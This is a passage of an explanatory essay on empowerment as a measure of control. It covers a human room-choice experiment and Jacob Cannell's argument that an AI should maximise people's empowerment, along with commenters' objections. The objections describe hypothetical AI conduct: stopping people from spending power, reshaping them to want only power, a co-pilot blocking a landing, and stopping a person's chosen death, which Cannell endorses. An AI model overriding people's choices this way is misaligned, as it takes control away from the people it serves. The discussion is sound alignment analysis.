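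Suppose a gold coin appears at random in one of eight places. In one room, an agent has two actions, each leading to a different place. The coin is in one of those two places a quarter of the time, and the right action then always gets it. In another room, each of the two actions leads at random to one of two places, and all four places are different. The coin is in one of those four places half the time, but the right action then gets it only half the time. An agent that takes the right action therefore has a 25% chance of collecting the coin in either room. Both rooms also have 1 bit of ordinary empowerment, since you can always tell from where the agent ends up which action it took.

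Modirshanechi and colleagues had 71 participants choose between rooms like these 132 times. The participants knew that the experimenter would pick the best available action once the coin appeared. Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 participants, with a normalised accuracy above 80%. A simple count of actions best explained the choices of 17, and a model that gave each room its own free value best explained those of the other four.

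Of the 50 participants, about two thirds preferred possible outcomes and one third preferred certain ones. None had an ℓ of exactly 1, although participants with that value would have collected the most gold on average. Their ℓ correlated with a component of their questionnaire answers (ρ = 0.45). People who believed more strongly that they control their own lives tended to have a lower ℓ, but Modirshanechi and colleagues say this needs more data.

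The experiment suggests that no single ranking of noisy situations matches everyone's sense of control. It gives no information about the horizon, because the coin was always one action away.

### Do patient agents all want empowerment?

Agents with very different distant goals need many of the same things first, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell infers from this that as an agent's discount rate approaches 1, the plans that maximise its empowerment become the plans that maximise its own values. An artificial intelligence could then help people by increasing their empowerment, without needing a detailed model of their values.

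Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which a simulated assistant in a maze tried to preserve another agent's choices. With a long enough horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the other agent go through a tunnel to a high reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the way, because the other agent would have had fewer options in the tunnel.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objects that an AI of this kind would want people to accumulate power and never spend it. He adds that the AI would gain nothing from their particular goals and might prefer to turn them into people who want only power. Cannell replies that any conflict comes from short planning horizons or discounting the future too heavily. He also argues that much apparent spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. For example, money spent on an evening with friends can improve someone's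 social position. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception, and he would use learned human values for such short-term matters.

Patience doesn't remove the conflict in every world. Suppose an agent in the last cell of the long corridor can wait there indefinitely. While it waits, it has seventeen possible next states, or 4.09 bits of one-step empowerment. Once it enters a room, it has 0 bits forever. Whatever the discount rate, an agent that collects empowerment therefore waits forever, while an agent that likes one of the sixteen rooms best enters that room immediately. With independent random rewards, entering a room immediately is the right choice for sixteen goals out of seventeen.

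Another commenter points to a similar result in *Assistance via Empowerment*, where an artificial co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot hovered and prevented the landing. Cannell answers that hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon, and that with limited fuel and years of life after the mission, landing would be more empowering. This is a good reply for that case, but it depends on the goal leading to further options, and a permanent room doesn't lead to any.

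JenniferRM raises the case of a person who decides to die after centuries of a full life. A dead agent has no empowerment at any horizon, so an AI that maximised this person's empowerment would try to stop her. Cannell agrees, and thinks a well-designed AI should try to stop her, because most such wishes are caused by suffering and people would rather have the suffering removed. Another commenter disagrees and notes that several countries allow euthanasia.

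One objection, which doesn't involve giving up power, is that a person's actions could have enormous influence that she can't use to get anything she wants. For example, an AI could put her in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The box resembles the device with swapped wires, except that she could never work out the new wiring.

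Cannell's argument therefore holds only if the horizon is long and goals rarely require a permanent commitment. He concedes that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, beyond "some reasonable future time cutoff". The commenter who described the co-pilot replies that this cutoff is hard to choose, because an AI with too short a cutoff is short-sighted and one with too long a cutoff never lets anyone spend their money. Cannell suggests elsewhere in the discussion that the AI could discount empowerment at the same rate as the people it serves, but he adds that going too far in this direction would weaken the convergence his argument depends on.
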